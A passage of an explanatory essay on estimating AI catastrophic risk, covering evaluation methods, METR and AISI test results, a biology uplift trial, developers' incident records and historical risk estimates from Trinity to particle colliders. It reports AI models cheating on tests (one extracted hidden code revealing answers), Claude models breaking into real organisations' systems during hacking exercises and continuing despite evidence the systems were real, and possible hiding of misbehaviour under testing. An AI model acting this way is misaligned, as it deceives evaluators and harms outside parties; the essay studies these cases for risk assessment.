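Most of the techniques helped as much as multiplying the model's training by more than 5, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. These figures came from existing results rather than new experiments, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often specific to one kind of task, so a model that does arithmetic as if it had twenty times the training may be no better at anything else. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave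 a safety margin by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, since somebody might improve it cheaply after release.

By 2026, models were attempting much longer tasks, and their scores depended heavily on how long testers let them work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two hacking tests, for a total of twelve models.

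The team measured work in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Each attempt in the main experiment could use at least 5 million tokens, and up to 30 million on some problems, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its progress and continued, and it could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in only five of those attempts did the team tell it whether each answer was right.

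Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including hacking and mathematics. Newer models reached higher scores with large budgets, so tests with a fixed limit can miss more of a model's ability with each generation. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a gain of around 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

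An evaluator who stopped at 5 million tokens would have wrongly recorded 8% of the hacking tasks as failures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, advises evaluators to use large token budgets for recent models.

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models. But a model that gets immediate feedback on whether its answer is right has help it would lack on an unsolved problem, though hackers can usually tell whether they have got in. The mathematics results also come from only twelve problems.

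Giving a weak model more time to run can't make it match the best one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the gains from extra running time shrink and eventually level off, and that models with more training score higher at any given level of computing power used to run them. A model with a tenth of the training needs roughly 25 times as much computing power when it runs to make up the difference.

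A developer can therefore plot a model's score against its budget. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the measured score is too low. If it had levelled off, a larger budget alone would probably add little, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or poor memory management can also make a score level off.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, criticises papers that don't explain how testers elicited a model's abilities. According to the audit, a claim about a model's abilities without that explanation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

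Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that anyone who can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark can also train a model to do it. It recommends adding a few long, realistic tasks in which people help the model past irrelevant obstacles, such as a website's check for robots. A few such tasks can't show how often a model succeeds, but they may show what it can do at its best.

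### Three scores for one model

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon refers to the time people would need, not how long the model runs.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts:

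| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester excludes those five tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The ten attempts are the same in each case, but the model passes the 50% mark only under the last rule.

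METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the model look less able than it is. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the top of the interval for that figure is almost 900 times the bottom. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

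METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These judgements may well be right, but the time horizon gives them little support. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed METR's usual rule and still misled readers about how much METR knew.

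OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions in response to the review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The cheating was itself evidence about the model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the open cheating, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaves much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A clean test result would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, as it is for any model that recognises tests.

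### Newer versions and unreleased models

AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

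A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This is weak evidence that the newer version was stronger, because if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would have differed by at least this much 37% of the time. Better evidence is that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

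The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so neither result shows that it could break into a well-defended company. The April version's performance was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. But a risk estimate based only on that version would have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Developers should say which version they tested, and test again if they release a different one.

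Estimates of how fast models are improving have changed too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

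AISI doesn't know whether these two models mark a new, faster trend. It has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. AISI also limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, although it knows this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

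A developer's unreleased models are another source of evidence that outsiders rarely see. In autumn 2026, METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models.

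In this case, looking inside the company changed the estimate only slightly, and the published figure of 1.7 is well within METR's interval. Some of the internal evidence would have been a much worse guide than the published figure. In informal polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

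METR's access gave its estimate more weight, but readers can't check most of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had disagreements and doubts.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people can do with a model's help. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading AI models, without the developers' safety filters, and the other 76 to have the internet but no AI.

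The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

This difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully say that the largest trial of its kind found no significant benefit from AI help. That doesn't show that AI adds no risk. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI making novices much less likely to succeed, and also with AI more than doubling their chances.

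The trial also had little power to detect an effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts who forecast the result expected 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

Suppose you thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and if AI had no effect, it would correctly find no significant difference about 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, learning only that there was no significant difference would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to about 60%. The actual counts would raise it to about 70%, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI. That still leaves about a 30%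 chance that AI doubles the odds.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of these, more people succeeded with AI than without it. A later analysis that combined the data from all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers decided on this analysis only after they saw how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

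A risk estimate also has to cover people other than the average novice. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models, and a catastrophe might need only one person to succeed. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received partway through. A developer releasing a stronger model would have to look for trials of newer models or run its own. If it has no such trial, it should say that its evidence about people comes from trials of older models.

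The trial is also evidence against the more alarming claims. Its later analysis makes an average effect of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and anyone who looked only at those scores would probably have expected novices to benefit much more. In practice, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Warnings about biological weapons that rest only on written tests therefore leave out important evidence, as do reassurances that rest only on the trial's main result.

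### Evidence in the developers' own records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation during a hacking exercise.

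Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them.

Anthropic therefore had evidence of these incidents for about three months before anyone there recognised it. It was in much the same position as the earlier developer with a million unread transcripts. Until August, Anthropic described the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "very low".

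An earlier review would have found the incidents only if someone had known what to look for. The models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic found them in a day because it searched for runs in which a model might have reached the internet.

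No one needs hindsight to check whether a closed test environment is really closed, even if the right search is easier to think of after another company has announced a similar accident. Anthropic accepts that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly.

Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic reported this fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had overlooked a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no other cases as serious.

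The same outside company had built all four exercises, and each had an internet connection that should not have been there. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time, it could probably have prevented the other three.

Closer study also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, it described the incidents mainly as operational failures because, it said, the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It later restarted models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed.

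Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The models said they believed the exercise was a simulation, which it was, so these figures may not predict what the models would do to real systems.

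OpenAI also learned of an incident late. It found out only in August 2026 about access to an Australian government portal that had happened in June, so any estimate it gave in between could not have accounted for the incident.

These incidents show that a model can carry on with a harmful task despite good evidence that the harm is real, and a developer should take this into account when estimating the risk from later models. They don't show how often models cause harm in ordinary use. In the four Anthropic cases, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking and had instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack.

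Anthropic ran the exercises to find out how dangerous its models were, but the testing itself caused harm because it led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar case from AISI's own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Such access is useful because it makes a test more realistic, but it also means that people outside the test bear some of the risk.

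Searching old records is much safer than running another dangerous test, because reading a stored transcript can't cause an attack. A developer should search those records before running such a test or telling the public that the risk is low.

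## Earlier estimates of catastrophe and expert forecasts about AI

AI developers have to estimate the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Physicists and engineers have done the same for bombs, reactors, spacecraft and particle colliders. We now know a good deal about how they reached four of those estimates, including which evidence they gathered first and which they left until later or never looked at.

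### Trinity and the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not get hot enough. But nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

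The following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. A reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They didn't know the fusion rate, so they used the size of the nuclei to choose a pessimistic one, and found that the losses still exceeded the gains. The margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, but only much larger bombs could produce those. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate, without telling the experimenters why it was needed. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

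A pessimistic assumption can therefore stand in for a missing measurement if the worst plausible value still gives a safe answer. But the argument must cover every way the disaster could happen, and the report conceded that burning might spread in some more complicated way.

The best-known number dates from 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the report contains no such probability and no results that could be used to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct Buck's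 account, and thinks Compton probably did give her the figure. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, still repeated Buck's figure of three in a million in 1975 to warn of a real danger. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Readers of their exchange could not check the calculation, because the government kept the report secret until 1979. An addendum to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

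### Trinity and GPT-4

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. Konopinski and his colleagues ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, then added that the risks needed further research. Häggström argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without knowing that it was safe.

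Part of this comparison is weaker than it looks. Konopinski and his colleagues wrote their closing sentence a year after the Trinity test, so it could not have influenced the decision to go ahead. Bethe later said it had never occurred to him that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists also end many papers with a call for further research, even when the subject is safe.

The evidence also differed, and in this respect OpenAI's reassurance was less well supported than Bethe's. The physicists could compare energy gains with energy losses, and nitrogen's tendency to fuse is a fixed property that a laboratory could later measure. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what a language model can do, and a model's abilities change when someone gives it better tools.

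On the other hand, if Bethe had been wrong, a single explosion would have killed everyone. A model that could replicate itself would still have had to try to do so, escape and cause serious harm, and OpenAI might have noticed and withdrawn it. But AI developers keep releasing new models, and Häggström warns that the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. Once confirmed, Bethe's argument applied to every later bomb of similar size, whereas a developer needs new evidence for each more capable model.

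### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No accident at an American nuclear power station had ever killed a member of the public, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting past disasters. Instead, they broke possible accidents into steps and estimated the chance of each from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts failed. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, both will happen about once in 100,000 years.

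The team studied two reactors in detail and estimated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per year that a reactor's core would melt. Most of these accidents would kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people was about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. This comparison included only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer.

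Outside scientists and members of Congress objected to the Reactor Safety Study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group praised the study's method and couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. Some of the data were thin, some of the statistics were poor, and it is hard to account for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. One such event was the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

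An uncertainty range is also an estimate and needs its own evidence. A developer that puts a risk at "between 0.05% and 0.2%" makes a stronger claim than one that says "about 0.1%, but we could easily be wrong by a factor of ten".

In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for perhaps 450 years in total, so the study's figure implied about a 2% chance of a melted core by that point. One accident can't show that the figure was wrong. But the study's list of weak points was more useful than its total, because it had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes would account for much of the danger, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

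### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

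The managers had little evidence for their figure. One NASA document argued that the chance of success had to be very close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. Feynman looked instead at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought great care might bring the failure rate of the shuttle's boosters below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A safety officer at the launch site had already compiled this record, so the managers could have consulted it too.

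NASA also treated near misses as evidence of safety. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier flights. When the gas eroded one seal a third of the way through, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the engineers hadn't designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

The night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold, the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals. Those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later included the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be only about 1 in 300. NASA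 and Thiokol already had these records and could have made the comparison that evening, before launching at close to freezing.

The engineers' managers had overruled them, but Feynman worked for neither organisation, and the commission could question anyone. After the accident, NASA redesigned the joints between the booster sections and made more use of numerical risk assessment. The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, or about once in 68 flights. That rate is much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

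### The collider reviews

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one for Brookhaven and one connected with CERN, the European physics laboratory.

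Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think that this couldn't happen, and they also found evidence in nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would notice if strangelets were destroying many stars. From this evidence, each group calculated upper bounds on the risk from ten years of experiments. The CERN group's main bound was 1 in 50 million. The Brookhaven group's bounds ranged from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were, and it described even the weaker ones as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

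Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought this was plainly wrong. With six billion people on Earth, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven group improved its weakest bound to 1 in 100,000, but that still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The CERN group also claimed its result showed the collider could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a 1 in 50 million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

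These are all upper bounds, as Kent stresses, and the true risk may be zero. To judge whether a bound is reassuring on its own, he suggests asking whether you would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. The same question applies to a developer whose model has passed 3,000 trials without a failure. If a failure rate of 0.1% would be unacceptable, the developer needs more evidence or a good separate argument.

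Nobody had agreed beforehand what risk would be acceptable. Kent cited British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone would have to be well below one in a million billion per year. He argued that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds. He also noted that neither group had worked out how confident it was in the assumptions behind its bounds.

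Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research, and he accepted that this was partly fair. Kent's standard may also be impossible to meet, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is far greater than one in a million billion, as Ord and colleagues' formula shows. Even if these objections are right, a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth is not a comfortable margin.

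Kent could challenge the reviews because both groups had made their papers public. The Brookhaven group then removed its reassuring remarks about the bounds, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on theory to make its case. As Kent understood it, though, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again, and its website still directed readers to the old version in April 2003. He wanted risk limits to be agreed well before any future experiment, and he wanted reviewers who had no stake in whether it went ahead.

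### What forecasters say about AI

Advanced AI has no natural record like the Moon's, so researchers have asked people to judge the risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the risk of extinction. They spent months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuading one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

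| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median forecasts were 12% and about 2% for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since the tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The exchange of arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The organisers reported that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

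The institute then studied the disagreement more closely, with one small group who were concerned about AI and another who were sceptical. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the ratio between them had narrowed only a little, from 250 to about 170.

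*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes some of the reasons the concerned group and the sceptics disagreed. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

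Even evidence that both groups accept might not bring their estimates closer together. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them would grow from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. Only very strong evidence would bring them close together. Even if the result were 1,000 times as likely in the dangerous world, the first person would reach only 50%, while the second would reach 99.7%.

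Surveys can reach far more people, though each person spends much less time on the questions. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. With one wording, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

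Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The share of all those contacted who would give a figure of at least 10% could therefore be from about 6%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 91%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is likely, but the organisers could learn more by following up with a random sample of those who didn't reply than by sending the same invitation to thousands more researchers.

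### Whether to state numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. She can also calculate from a well-tested theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Or she can offer her own judgement, but then people need a reason to trust it.

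Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't show who is good at judging very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, and even then the difference hardly affects their scores. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

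This is a good objection to trusting someone's forecasts of extinction just because she predicts elections well. But organisers could choose different questions. Suppose that both forecasters judge the same 500 rare and independent events, and one says 1% each time while the other says one in a million. If none of the events happens, the 1% forecasts look very bad, because if they were right, the chance of seeing no events was less than 1%. Tetlock's project on smaller disasters might provide tests of this kind. Such tests would not show whether skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over to predicting the end of humanity.

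Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible if it then happens, so guessing high is safer.

They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander's defense of the practice. They also accept that such forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. But they object that officials might restrict what people can do based on a number nobody can justify. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

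One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The reader added that if policies should make sense when the risk is tiny, they should also make sense when it is large.

A developer that declines to give a number still has to decide whether to release its model. In the release example, if a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, release makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%. A developer that releases the model is therefore acting as if the chance is lower than that, whatever it says in public. Giving a figure at least lets other people see this and object. Describing the risk in words is no clearer than giving a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered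 experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. People could tell that her optimism was unusual only because she gave the number.

Much of this dispute concerns who has to produce the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. Price puts it on people who dismiss the danger, because their mistakes would do more harm. Häggström says developers should show the risk is small before they release a model. Developers have the best access to the evidence, so it is reasonable to expect them to justify a low estimate. A government that wants to ban a whole class of models should also explain its reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an average of unexplained guesses is a poor reason for a ban.

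### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains why with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen.

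Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. In his scheme, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean any of these:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
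| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |

The first expert thinks she knows enough, while the second has almost no evidence either way and would learn a great deal from more. This has something in common with the weight of evidence, but it also separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. Lohn shows that the concerned and sceptical groups in the institute's study could give probabilities of 25% and 0.1% even if they agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about how much evidence there is against it.

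Lohn's method also requires its users to find out where experts got their evidence. Suppose two experts assign 0.045 and 0.06 to evidence for catastrophe, and each assign 0.7 to ignorance. If their evidence is independent, one standard rule for combining their views gives 0.078 for catastrophe, higher than either expert's figure, because each expert adds evidence. If both have read the same articles, a different rule gives 0.052. Most AI experts have read many of the same papers, so a survey that adds up their opinions may count one argument thousands of times.

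The developer still has to decide whether to release, because its 0.2% limit lies between the belief of 0.1% and the plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn admits that different rules for combining evidence can give very different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that the new numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. His two questions may be more useful than the arithmetic, because a developer that had to describe its evidence against catastrophe separately would find it harder to present a lack of evidence for catastrophe as reassuring.

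### Imagining the disaster first

Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lohn, mostly discuss how to judge catastrophes that have already been described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more worried about catastrophes nobody has thought of. Doctors can count how often a new drug causes liver damage because they know what liver damage looks like. But people don't have a full list of what could go wrong with advanced AI, and they tend to imagine only what has happened before.

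Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work of estimating catastrophic risk between two groups. One would write detailed scenarios of possible disasters. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The groups would repeat this regularly, and decision-makers would use the results. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the wind's speed and direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

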